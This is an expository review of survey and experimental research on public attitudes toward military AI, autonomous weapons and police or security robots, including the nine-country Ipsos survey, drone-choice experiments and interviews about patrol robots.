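The most detailed recent survey, by Jungherr and colleagues, asked about several uses of military AI. Ipsos conducted it online between January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 adult internet users in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. A Bavarian research institute for digital technology paid for the survey, and the researchers registered their hypotheses before they had any data.

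Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three involve lethal force and three do not, and within each group the AI makes progressively more of the decision. The table gives the average rating in the least and most favourable countries, with the United States for comparison.

| Use of AI | Lethal? | Lowest average | United States | Highest average |
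|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | No | 5.04 (Finland) | 5.22 | 5.50 (China) |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | No | 4.94 (UK) | 5.15 | 5.47 (China) |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.71 (UK) | 4.99 | 5.52 (China) |
| Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | Yes | 4.67 (UK) | 4.85 | 5.41 (China) |
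| Suggests attack options during combat | Yes | 4.45 (UK) | 4.83 | 5.40 (China) |
| Defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 3.89 (UK) | 4.31 | 5.06 (Taiwan) |

In all nine countries, people on average rated the lethal uses lower than the non-lethal ones, and rated the autonomous defence system lowest. They also disagreed most about that system. Americans rated it about half a point below software that suggests attacks, and people in Taiwan rated it only about a fifth of a point below.

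Respondents were more accepting of two kinds of decision support, target identification and attack suggestions, but the survey did not specify who would check the suggestions or for how long. Some respondents may have imagined a careful officer, and others a clerk with a minute for each target. Their approval therefore does not show that they would accept the hurried supervision that critics of such software worry about.

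The weapon in the last item is also a fairly mild example, a defence system that destroys "enemy units" on a battlefield. Respondents did not read about nearby civilians or a machine sent to find and kill people. Jungherr and colleagues accept that the item is a conservative test and expect that principled opposition would have mattered more for an offensive weapon. The average might well have been lower for such a weapon too.

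The article gives the midpoint of its 1-to-7 scale as 3.5 instead of 4, which makes the results look more favourable. With a midpoint of 3.5, every average in the table would count as support, including the British 3.89 for the autonomous system, which the article nevertheless describes as below the midpoint. The British average is slightly below the true midpoint of 4, though sampling error could account for the difference, and the German average of 4.15 and the Finnish 4.22 are only just above it. People in these countries were close to neutral about the autonomous system, so "support" overstates their approval.

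The same respondents rated a general statement that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement ranged from 5.5 out of 7 in China to 6.2 in Germany. Americans averaged 6.05, but they gave an average of 4.31 to a defence system that destroys enemy units with no human intervention. Differences in sample, sponsor or year cannot explain this gap, because both answers come from the same survey. Many people evidently hold the principle but make some allowance for a particular weapon, perhaps because it is defensive, or because "enemy units" sounds more like vehicles than people.

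### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues wanted to know whether people judge military AI as a form of AI, as a machine that kills, or as a form of military power. They combined each person's six ratings into one score and looked for attitudes associated with a high score.

Belief in the benefits of AI, such as economic growth and help for governments managing crises, was the strongest predictor of support for military AI. Its coefficient was 0.45, so respondents who scored one point higher on the benefits scale were on average 0.45 points more favourable to military AI, with the model's other variables held equal. Hawkishness, or readiness to accept military force, came second with 0.17. The coefficient for principled opposition to lethal autonomy was -0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

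Most respondents agreed with the principle, but the near-zero coefficient means that those who held it most firmly were no more hostile to the six uses as a whole than those who held it loosely. This makes sense because five of the six uses do not involve a machine killing on its own authority, and a person who objects to such killing has no particular reason to object to a use such as evacuation routes.

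In an unplanned analysis, Jungherr and colleagues looked at the autonomous defence system alone. To compare the predictors fairly, they measured each in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread. An increase of one standard deviation in principled opposition went with a rating 0.17 points lower, about eight times the figure for all six uses together. The same increase in perceived benefits went with a rating 0.74 points higher. So the principle does matter for the weapon it concerns, but general optimism about AI still predicted people's ratings better.

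Two findings went against the researchers' expectations. The first was that people who saw greater risks in AI, such as unemployment or a threat to humanity, were slightly more favourable to military AI (0.10). One explanation Jungherr and colleagues offer is that a dangerous technology seems more necessary if enemies will have it, which would fit the polls on rivals. The second was that people with more confidence in international rules and institutions were also more favourable (0.10). This counts against that explanation, because people who turn to military AI out of fear should be those who have lost that confidence.

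Another possible explanation is that some respondents tend to choose high numbers regardless of the statement. Agreement gave a high score on all the statements about benefits, risks and international order, so this habit would make agreement with each of them appear to be correlated with support. The survey measured principled opposition in the same way, so the habit would also hide part of its effect. Ipsos removed respondents who gave identical answers down a whole page in suspicious circumstances, but that would not catch a milder tendency.

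Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support, and the rest was among people within the same country. Some of the difference between countries reflected differences in attitudes that were linked to support everywhere. For example, the Chinese and Taiwanese respondents, who were the most favourable to military AI, also expected the most benefit from AI. Local security concerns were less strongly linked to support. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more favourable to military AI, as were Britons and Americans who trusted the United States more. None of these links shows cause and effect.

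### American polls in 2025 and 2026

Recent American polls also find strong support for keeping people in charge. In a March 2026 poll commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults whether military policy should require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill a target. Of these, 53 percent answered "definitely", 20 percent "probably", and only 12 percent said no. This is close to a direct question about having a human in the loop, and the majority is larger than in any of the Ipsos polls. But it is easy to favour a safeguard when its drawbacks are not mentioned, and respondents were not told that approval might come too late against an incoming attack or that a person might approve without really checking.

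CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey in which majorities of both parties also favoured an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents supported the survey's domestic proposals even after finding some merit in the argument that regulating AI could harm innovation. Polls on the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, such as those in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) and by YouGov (2026), are largely about whether military use of AI should be limited and who should set the limits.

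Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. These results do not show opposition to autonomous weapons, because the questions were not about weapons. Jungherr and colleagues also found that worry about AI was not associated with opposition to its military use.

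One of Quinnipiac's general questions bears indirectly on human control. Asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who mainly fears the people who use AI may not feel much safer knowing that one of them has to approve each strike.

Another poll, by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, asked how much Americans had heard about their military's use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran. Mother Jones reported that 8 percent had heard "a lot", almost two-thirds "only a little" and four in ten "nothing at all". These shares add up to well over 100 percent, so they cannot all be separate groups. The two-thirds may include the people who had heard nothing. Either way, very few Americans had heard much, but the exact split is uncertain and does not show whether people approved.

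The institute's earlier survey that year shows another difficulty in comparing polls over time. *Methodology and Acknowledgements* (Guyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the researchers gave parts of the sample different wordings of some questions and added "not sure" to the possible answers. A new "not sure" option can reduce both support and opposition without anyone having changed their mind.

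According to a Romanian press report, *Jumătate dintre tineri cred că statul Israel e inamic al SUA* (Vlădescu, 2026), a November 2026 survey for the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute found that Americans were growing more sceptical of military AI. Confidence in the armed forces had also fallen to its lowest level since the series began, so some of the new scepticism may be about the military more than about AI.

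### How a public can be both opposed and permissive

The finding that 62 percent of people oppose autonomous weapons is largely compatible with Jungherr and colleagues' description of public opinion as "conditionally permissive". The 62 percent comes from one question about autonomous weapons, while "conditionally permissive" summarises average ratings of six uses, only one of which is an autonomous weapon. A person who rates five uses 5 and the autonomous weapon 1 averages 4.33, which is above the midpoint, but still firmly opposes autonomous weapons.

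The weapon itself can also get a favourable average rating when most people oppose it. If six people out of ten rate it 3, mildly inappropriate, and the other four rate it 6, the average is 4.2, close to the German and American results. Jungherr and colleagues' averages are therefore compatible with majority opposition to the weapon in several countries, but do not prove it.

The remaining difference probably comes from the wording. Ipsos, polling for the campaign, asked about a whole class of weapons "in war" after mentioning their moral implications. Jungherr and colleagues asked about a defence system in a list that began with satellite images and evacuation routes, which may have made it seem like one more useful application. The polls are also five years apart and cover different countries, so some opinions may have changed.

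The results by age show how much poll answers depend on the question. Older people were more opposed to autonomous weapons in the Ipsos polls, but more favourable to military AI in the nine-country survey after Jungherr and colleagues controlled for their other attitudes. A campaigner who wants a ban on autonomous weapons and a ministry that wants software to analyse satellite images could both claim public support with some justification.

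### Conviction, knowledge and a real war

People can tell a pollster that machines should not kill without giving anything up. Carpenter's five-point scale separated strong opposition from mild, but even a strong answer does not show whether someone would vote on the issue, pay higher taxes for a more heavily staffed army or accept more casualties among their own soldiers. Opponents' moral reasons suggest conviction, but opposition falls when the question includes a rival, which suggests that some of it is weak or competes with a wish for security.

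Many people also have no settled opinion. In the nine-country survey, respondents could say that they were unable to assess a use. The share who did so for all six uses ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France. These respondents were more often older, female and less educated, and they tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy on principle. The average ratings exclude them and so probably make the public look somewhat more favourable than it is. Jungherr and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically when they studied the predictors, but these estimates do not represent opinions that the respondents had formed.

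It is even harder to learn from a peacetime poll what people would accept in a real war. National results are mixed on whether a nearby threat makes autonomous weapons more acceptable. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, only 41 percent of Israelis were opposed, and in 2026 the Taiwanese gave the autonomous defence system its highest rating. But South Korea, which faces a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons, was among the most strongly opposed countries in 2018, with 74 percent against, and the Finns, who share a long border with Russia, rated the system lower than the Spanish did. The nine-country survey did not include Ukraine, where responses would be most informative because people have lived with armed drones for years.

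## Survey experiments on autonomous weapons

Poll answers about military AI vary with what the question mentions, but the polls also differ in year, sample and sponsor. In survey experiments, researchers vary only the information respondents receive, so they can measure its effect. They have found that many people who reject autonomous weapons in general will accept one that is less likely to kill civilians by mistake.

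### Protecting troops and working better

The political scientist Michael Horowitz surveyed Americans in 2015 and published the results in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). He thought Carpenter's 2013 poll had asked about autonomous weapons "in a vacuum", so pacifists who oppose all weapons would count as opponents of autonomous ones, and respondents given no context might picture the Terminator.

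Millar and Moon's *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes another researcher's survey experiment. All respondents read that a person pilots a drone remotely, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, makes its own targeting and firing decisions. One group then said whether it approved of the United States developing such weapons, without reading anything further. Four other groups also read how the country would use them. Two of these groups read that the weapons would protect American personnel on ships and bases, and the other two read that they would be used to attack. Within each pair, one group read that the weapons would be more effective than the alternatives, and the other read that they would not.

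*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that support for autonomous weapons was 61 percent when they protected troops and worked better, and 41 percent when they attacked and worked no better. Carpenter, who analysed Horowitz's data, found that in the group given no scenario, 38 percent supported the weapons, 48 percent opposed them and 15 percent were unsure. The most favourable scenario therefore raised support by about 23 percentage points. The 20-point gap between the best and worst scenarios doesn't show whether protection or effectiveness mattered more, because both changed at once.

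The protective scenario also resembles the anti-missile guns that warships already carry. A respondent who approved of this scenario did not necessarily accept a weapon that searches for people to kill.

Millar and Moon doubt that scenarios of this kind measure opinions about autonomy. If a pollster asks whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism, people can answer from their views on terrorism without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. Similarly, almost any weapon could be used to protect sailors. Millar and Moon are less critical of the statement about effectiveness, because a weapon that works better than every alternative does differ from the others. They also suspect that mentioning enemies makes people angry and therefore more supportive of any weapon. In a 1998 psychology experiment, people who had just watched a bully beat up a teenager wanted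 harsher punishment for an unrelated act of negligence. When Millar and Moon wrote, no one had tested whether a sentence about militant groups has a similar effect on opinions about weapons.

### The dispute over public conscience

Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to argue from public opposition that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience to which the Martens Clause refers. Carpenter considered his survey experiment unsuitable for measuring the public conscience and biased in favour of the weapons, though she did not object to survey experiments as such. His scenarios mentioned the weapons' possible advantages but left out civilian deaths, malfunctions and the danger that leaders would go to war more readily, although people in her own poll had raised such worries unprompted. In a comment on Horowitz's reply, she wrote that he had in effect asked people to turn off their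 consciences long enough to answer. She uses "conscience" to mean what people consider moral, as distinct from what they consider useful.

Horowitz answered that he had tested whether context changes attitudes and had never claimed to measure conscience. Some of his respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons were worse because Carpenter had already found that most people were opposed, and the harder test was whether favorable information could change their minds. Had it failed to do so, that would have been strong evidence of settled opposition. He expected unfavorable information to increase opposition and thought someone should test this.

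He also pointed out weaknesses in Carpenter's preferred method of letting people explain their views in their own words. Many people have no settled opinion and may answer differently next time, and moral intuitions are hard to put into words. In a longer version of the reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, he added that the Martens Clause does not forbid people from weighing consequences when they consult their consciences.

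Carpenter is right that an experiment offering only advantages cannot show what people would think after hearing both sides. Her poll also found that opponents tended to give moral reasons while supporters mostly spoke of American lives and interests, which Horowitz's experiment could not show. Horowitz's experiment does show that a substantial part of the public changes its answer when the weapon has a useful purpose. This is a reason for caution about citing one poll as the view of humanity, but it does not show that the public conscience permits the weapons, because the benefits the experiment offered, safer sailors and better weapons, are mainly practical. A better test would also offer a plainly moral benefit, such as fewer civilian deaths.

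### Error

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran a survey experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (*Security Studies*, 2023). In June 2022 they recruited 999 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform. Participants read about a United Nations-backed force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could strike with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one, and a computer program would choose it for the other without further human input. Either drone would keep the troops out of danger but might hit civilians by mistake.

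This choice avoids one problem Horowitz saw in Carpenter's poll. Both options are armed drones on the same mission, so a general dislike of weapons cannot explain a preference for the piloted one.

Each participant read one of five versions, assigned at random. The 7 percent in the table is the published figure for the group given no further information, and the other percentages are approximations calculated from the published odds ratios.

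| What participants read about the two drones | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 7% |
| Both are equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents | about 13% |
| Equally likely, and officers will answer for unlawful civilian deaths | about 16% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat more likely to make this mistake | about 61% |
| The piloted drone is much more likely to make this mistake | about 66% |

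The largest change came when the autonomous drone went from being equally accurate to being somewhat more accurate. About 13 in 100 people would choose the autonomous drone after reading that the risks were equal, compared with about 61 in 100 after reading that the piloted drone's risk was somewhat higher. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone rose by a factor of 10.24, from roughly 0.15 (13 to 87) to about 1.55, but the number of people choosing it rose less than fivefold. The information about higher risk changed the choice of about 48 people in 100. Each group had roughly 195 members, so sampling error could add or remove about eight.

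A much larger advantage in accuracy added only about five more points, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who cared about accuracy evidently needed only a modest improvement. About a third still chose the piloted drone when it was much more likely to hit civilians. Some may think a machine should never decide whom to kill, while others may not have believed the figures.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also asked another 300 Americans to estimate how often each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. The average estimates were about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. When people oppose autonomous weapons in a poll that gives no context, they are therefore often assuming that these weapons make more mistakes. That assumption does not explain the whole objection, because people who thought the risks roughly equal still tended to prefer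 the piloted drone. In the main experiment, support for the autonomous drone rose from 7 to about 13 percent when participants read that the risks were equal, but this smaller effect was no longer reliable once the researchers excluded inattentive participants or weighted the sample to match the population.

Most participants who chose the piloted drone after receiving no information about risk also said they did so because they feared mistakes. They often thought a person would be better at telling civilians from fighters, or that the technology was not advanced enough yet.

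### Responsibility

A promise of accountability did not reliably increase support for autonomous weapons, as it should have if people oppose them because nobody would answer for their mistakes. One group read that officers in the chain of command had a duty to keep the risk to civilians low and would be held accountable if the strike killed civilians unlawfully. Support was about 16 percent in this group, compared with about 13 percent in the group that read only that the risks were equal. Chance could easily produce this difference, and the researchers again found no reliable effect when they repeated the comparison with a larger sample.

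When asked directly in a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, and 55 percent thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. But those who thought so were no less likely than others to choose the autonomous drone. Only 8 of the 216 people in the main experiment's control group mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice, but more than half of the opponents in the Ipsos polls selected it from a list of concerns. Many of those opponents probably would not have thought of it without the list.

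The result does not prove that the public would accept a responsibility gap. Participants who already assumed that some officer would take the blame learned nothing from the promise, and no group read that everyone would escape punishment. People who wanted an officer to control the drone, not just answer for it afterwards, would also have had little reason to change their minds.

### Dignity

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka could not randomly vary how dignified the autonomous drone was, so they measured how much people cared about dignity. A month later, 836 of the participants rated the statements that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also said whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods.

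Respondents with higher scores were somewhat less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The link was not statistically significant in the groups that had read that this drone was more accurate, which suggests that many people set their concern aside if fewer civilians might die. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on accuracy because it is a correlation and did not hold when the researchers weighted the sample. The statement that only humans should kill humans is also almost a question about autonomous weapons, so some link between agreeing with it and rejecting an autonomous drone was to be expected.

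"Dignity" may also be the wrong word for what people feel. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone or the other, yet 41 percent thought it less ethical to be killed by the computer program. No participant in the main experiment used the word to explain their choice, though some objected in principle, and one wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". When the researchers compared eight beliefs about the drones, three predicted which one people chose: how often each would hit civilians, how likely it was to complete the mission and how ethical the killing would be. This comparison involved only about 160 people, but it suggests that moral judgement matters to the public even if philosophers' arguments about dignity do not describe it well.

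### The same test in four countries

The autonomous drone may have looked better partly because the respondents were Americans, who could be unusually willing to trust military technology, and partly because the enemy was the terrorist group Boko Haram, which may have made people worry less about how the weapon worked. *Mind over Metal* (2026), by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann, addressed both possibilities with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

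According to the summary in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk changed opinion similarly in all four countries. The type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, and they were also more supportive of military AI in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues.

The American reaction to accuracy therefore seems not to be unique to Americans, although the evidence covers only four large countries. The finding about the enemy also weakens, but does not rule out, Millar and Moon's suspicion that anger at terrorists inflates support. An aggressive state can make people angry too, and an effect may be too small for an experiment to detect. Chinese and German respondents can start from different levels of support and still react alike to the same information, so different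 national poll results do not mean that people in those countries reason differently.

### Objections that last and objections that change

Horowitz and Carpenter had disagreed about whether people follow their consciences or their interests. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, add a second distinction, between objections to what a weapon is and objections to what it does. They argue that these two things together determine how stable an attitude is. In a draft of the article, Horowitz and Maxey (2020) named four types of reaction, which can be illustrated as follows:

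- **Moral instinct:** a person thinks it wrong for a machine to kill, whatever the results. This is principled opposition, and new evidence about accuracy should hardly affect it.
- **Moral outcome:** a person feels just as strongly, but about dead civilians. If the machine killed fewer of them, the same conviction would be a reason to support it.
- **Operational outcome:** a person mainly wants to know whether the weapon works and can be won over by good performance without any change of moral view.
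- **Technology skeptics:** a person distrusts the machine but does not regard the matter as one of right and wrong.

Horowitz and Maxey tested the theory in two surveys within the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They first found that moral concerns persisted in attitudes to autonomous weapons, then measured how moral conviction varied from person to person and checked whether people's reasoning fitted the categories. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had different reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all the protection of civilians.

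The second type matters most for the dispute about conscience. Carpenter treated people who changed their minds in response to benefits as departing from their moral beliefs. That is plausible if the benefit is greater safety for American sailors, but someone who accepts an autonomous drone because it would kill fewer villagers may be following their conscience consistently. Outcome-based opposition can therefore be moral, and only part of the moral opposition found in polls is principled.

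Some evidence suggests that people reason differently about autonomous weapons than about piloted ones. Millar and Moon describe a 2012 study in which participants first considered armed Predator drones flown by remote operators and then autonomous ones. Some who had supported the piloted drones for practical reasons, such as the safety of soldiers, rejected the autonomous ones because they believed humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, and only the introduction to piloted drones mentioned the safety of pilots, so the survey's design may partly explain the contrast.

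No one has yet measured exactly how many people oppose autonomous weapons on principle. In the American drone experiment, about a third rejected the autonomous drone even when it was much more accurate. That is close to the roughly 40 percent who gave the moral reason in the 2018 Ipsos poll. Like the poll figure, it may be an overestimate, because it can include people who doubted the promised accuracy.

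A study registered by Chan and Kurtis (2026), *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, was designed to measure this group more directly. They planned to ask about 1,500 Americans how much better an AI system would have to perform before they accepted it. The options would rise from 1 to 100 percent and include never accepting it. Half the participants would consider weapons and half AI judges, and within each half some would read that a person authorizes or can override every decision. Participants could also raise or cut a $100 donation to an organisation that campaigns against such AI, which for the weapons groups is Stop Killer Robots. Doubling or cancelling the donation would cost them a 75-cent bonus. The sum is small, but an ordinary poll does not require people to give up any money to act on their views.

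### Science fiction

Carpenter's 2013 poll tested the phrase "killer robots", which supporters of autonomous weapons sometimes accuse campaigners of using to frighten the public. Some respondents read about "lethal robots" and a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", and others about "robotic weapons" and a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". Their answers were much the same. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had.

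Kevin Young and Carpenter then tested whether films and television influence opinion of autonomous weapons, as they explain in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion, to bring the films to mind, and half answered afterwards. Across the whole sample, neither the reminder nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect.

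People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed when they answered questions about films before the questions about weapons. The difference between heavy and light viewers is only a correlation. People who enjoy such films may have thought more about robots or been more suspicious of them to begin with. The effect of question order is better evidence because respondents were randomly assigned to an order, but it comes from a small part of the sample.

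Young and Carpenter infer that Americans oppose autonomous weapons mainly because of legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. Few people in Carpenter's earlier poll mentioned science fiction when they gave their reasons. This supports the inference and makes Horowitz's concern about the Terminator seem less serious. But the experiment tested only the effect of reminding people of films. Most Americans had grown up with stories about dangerous machines, and there was no randomly assigned group without this exposure. If those stories had already taught people to expect machines to run out of control, a short list of titles would add little, and the experiment would not detect the stories' influence.

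### Other weapons people dislike

Public aversion to autonomous weapons could resemble the aversion to chemical or nuclear weapons, which is strong enough to be called a taboo. The best recent comparison of disfavoured weapons, *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026), does not include autonomous ones. It reports a January 2023 survey of 1,046 Americans about military strikes whose expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and weapon type varied at random. This design, a *conjoint experiment*, lets researchers separate the influence of each feature.

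Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* reports that civilian casualties had the most influence on which strikes respondents preferred. They favored strikes that killed fewer civilians, even when the mission was less likely to succeed. The type of weapon also mattered, even when casualties and effectiveness were the same. Respondents liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often chose a strike with a weapon they disliked less over one that was more effective or killed fewer people.

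This shows that people can be highly sensitive to civilian deaths and still reject a whole category of weapon. Similarly, participants in the drone experiment reacted strongly to accuracy, but a minority still refused the more accurate machine. The ranking does not establish that autonomous weapons belong near chemical weapons, because chemical and biological weapons are subject to nearly universal bans, which may strengthen people's aversion to them, while no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Allison and colleagues mention autonomous systems only in passing, as an example of more precise weapons that might be easier to use because they distance people morally from killing. However, the Americans who estimated the drones' error rates expected them to be imprecise.

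### The limits of a short scenario

Participants in the drone experiment were given error rates from "previous operations". No such record exists for an autonomous drone attacking a village, so a real commander would have to rely on tests, a manufacturer's claims or a few earlier strikes. The 61 percent who chose the more accurate autonomous drone therefore show that people may want such a drone if it really is more accurate and they believe it is. This result does not show that the public would accept a weapon available today or believe a defence ministry that promised better accuracy.

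Participants who answered "neither" were then required to pick one of the drones, so the percentage who preferred the autonomous drone could include people who thought the strike should not happen at all. The percentage measures a preference between two ways of attacking, not approval of either. It also cannot be compared directly with the 61 percent in Horowitz's experiment, where people said whether the United States should develop the weapons.

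A scenario of a few paragraphs leaves out most of what people would hear in a real controversy. Respondents saw no pictures of victims, heard no general or campaigner dispute the figures, and had no relatives in the village or the army. Participants in the drone experiment were also better educated than average: 63 percent held a degree, compared with 48 percent of the population by the researchers' figures.

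The experiments provide even less evidence about lasting change. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed their participants again after a month, but they asked about dignity and did not test whether the information about accuracy still influenced them. They had also given everyone a short debriefing to counteract any effect of the scenario. Earlier psychological research suggests that people forgive human mistakes more readily than those of machines, so a single widely reported error by an autonomous weapon might undo much of the support gained from a good average record.

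## Surveys, interviews and trials on police and security robots

People judging an autonomous weapon usually picture it attacking others in another country, whereas a police or security robot may patrol the car park where they leave their own car. Researchers can therefore ask them whether the robot would make them feel safer. Few people expect a robot to reassure them more than a human officer does, and those who hope for some protection often want to know who controls it.

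Liking a robot, trusting it, obeying it and feeling safer around it are easy to confuse. A visitor to an office building may like the robot that checks passes at the entrance because it is polite, trust it to read her pass correctly and obey it when it tells her to wait, yet feel less safe because it carries a stun gun. Researchers have measured how comfortable people are after handling a real robot and observed whether people do what a robot tells them. Much of the evidence on trust in robot guards comes from studies that used videos, and most of the evidence on feeling safer comes from studies that used verbal descriptions and photographs.

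### Robots compared with human officers

In January 2023, interviewers telephoned 1,282 adults across Taiwan and asked them to imagine robots as police officers. Only 28.7 percent agreed that robots would make people feel safer than human officers do, and 66.5 percent disagreed. The question is unusually direct, but a person who would feel equally safe with either could reasonably disagree. It also left out places that have no guard, where people might find a patrol robot more reassuring than nobody.

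Thirty percent of the same respondents thought robots would provide better medical care than human doctors, and 45.6 percent thought they would provide better service than human civil servants. The researchers had expected robots to be least welcome where the human professional already has the most authority over the public. People often don't understand how such a professional reaches a decision, and a machine that nobody can question might make them feel even more powerless.

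The percentages fit this theory, but they could also be explained more simply if people were reacting to the stakes, whatever they thought about authority. A doctor's or police officer's mistake can harm someone's health or take away their freedom, while a clerk's mistake usually wastes time. The questions were also worded differently, since only the police question was about feeling safe.

Respondents who believed that technology helps people speak freely and gives disadvantaged groups fairer chances were more willing to accept robots in these roles. Those who expected governments to control people's thoughts with technology, or who feared that their own skills would become obsolete, were also more willing, but to a lesser degree. Jungherr and colleagues found a similar pattern in attitudes to military AI. In both studies, a habit of agreeing with every statement may explain part of the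 pattern. Together with age, education, gender and familiarity with technology, these beliefs explained only 8 percent of the variation in acceptance of the robots. The analysis did not include confidence in the police, which other research suggests is important.

### Confidence in the police

In *Predictors of public support for AI in policing*, Guler, Kula and Boke analysed answers from 583 people in three northeastern US states. People who had more confidence in law enforcement, those who favoured police funding and those who knew more about AI were more supportive of police use of AI.

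Guler, Kula and Boke also divided attitudes to AI into beliefs, feelings and behaviour. Feelings and behaviour predicted support for AI in policing, but beliefs did not. So two people who agree about what AI can do could still disagree about whether the police should use it, because one of them finds it unsettling.

This seems to conflict with the nine-country survey, in which belief in the benefits of AI was the strongest predictor of support for its military use. The two results may be compatible, because people who think well of AI generally also feel good about it, and a statistical model that includes both may attribute most of their shared link with support to feelings. Guler and colleagues suggest that public engagement that addresses emotions may work better than information alone. Their survey recorded attitudes at one time and did not try to change them, so this suggestion still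 needs testing.

Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, ran an experiment on the organisation behind the technology. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they asked 4,198 Americans to imagine that a law enforcement agency was considering an AI tool. They had registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant read one of eight versions of the story, assigned at random, which differed in three respects:

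- The agency was either the local sheriff's office or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).
- The tool either predicted where crime was likely to occur, so that the agency could send officers there, or reviewed cases for signs of misconduct by officers.
- The agency either admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully, or did not mention the matter.

Every version also warned that such systems might make errors and violate privacy.

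Participants trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also somewhat more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and to share personal data to improve it. But on average they slightly opposed the plan for both agencies. Average support was 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

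The preference for the sheriff came mainly from Republicans. People who identified as Republicans trusted the sheriff about 0.6 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff very slightly less. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for local control from a preference for one's own party. The result might have been different with a city police chief.

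Whether the tool monitored the public or the police made no difference on average. Strong Democrats rated the misconduct tool 3.08 and the crime-prediction tool 2.99, while strong Republicans rated them 2.58 and 2.70. Democrats were more favourable to both tools, although they felt about 16 points cooler towards the police on a 100-point scale. Low regard for the police therefore does not always lead to opposition to police AI. Democrats may like AI more in general, or they may hope that software will be less biased than officers. Among people who feel the same way about AI, confidence in the police can still increase support, which is closer to what Guler and colleagues measured.

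An agency's admission that it lacked resources and expertise had no detectable effect on any of the four answers. Schiff and colleagues find this worrying, because an agency without trained staff is less able to use AI responsibly. If the public does not notice the problem, it will not press the agency to solve it. However, some participants who dislike police AI may have been relieved that the agency could not yet make full use of it, which would partly offset the concern of others.

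All this evidence is about software. People come across a robot on a pavement without having asked to, and they can see its size, shape and camera. Interviews give a better idea of what they think of it.

### What people think a patrol robot can do

Marcu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?*, interviewed 17 people in the United States by video or telephone in the summer and autumn of 2020. They showed each participant photographs of an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street, edited to include a Knightscope K5 patrol robot. None had knowingly encountered a security robot before, so they had to work out from the pictures what it was for.

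Participants thought a security robot like the K5 might recognise faces, record conversations, detect drugs or other substances, scan people for weapons and communicate with their phones, and some imagined it carrying a Taser or a gun. The K5's advertised features are more modest, and include all-round video, detection of people and unusual heat, an intercom and remote monitoring. One participant felt comfortable because the robot looked expensive and well made, and inferred that it would probably do its job well. A robot's design can therefore lead someone to trust it without any information about how well it performs.

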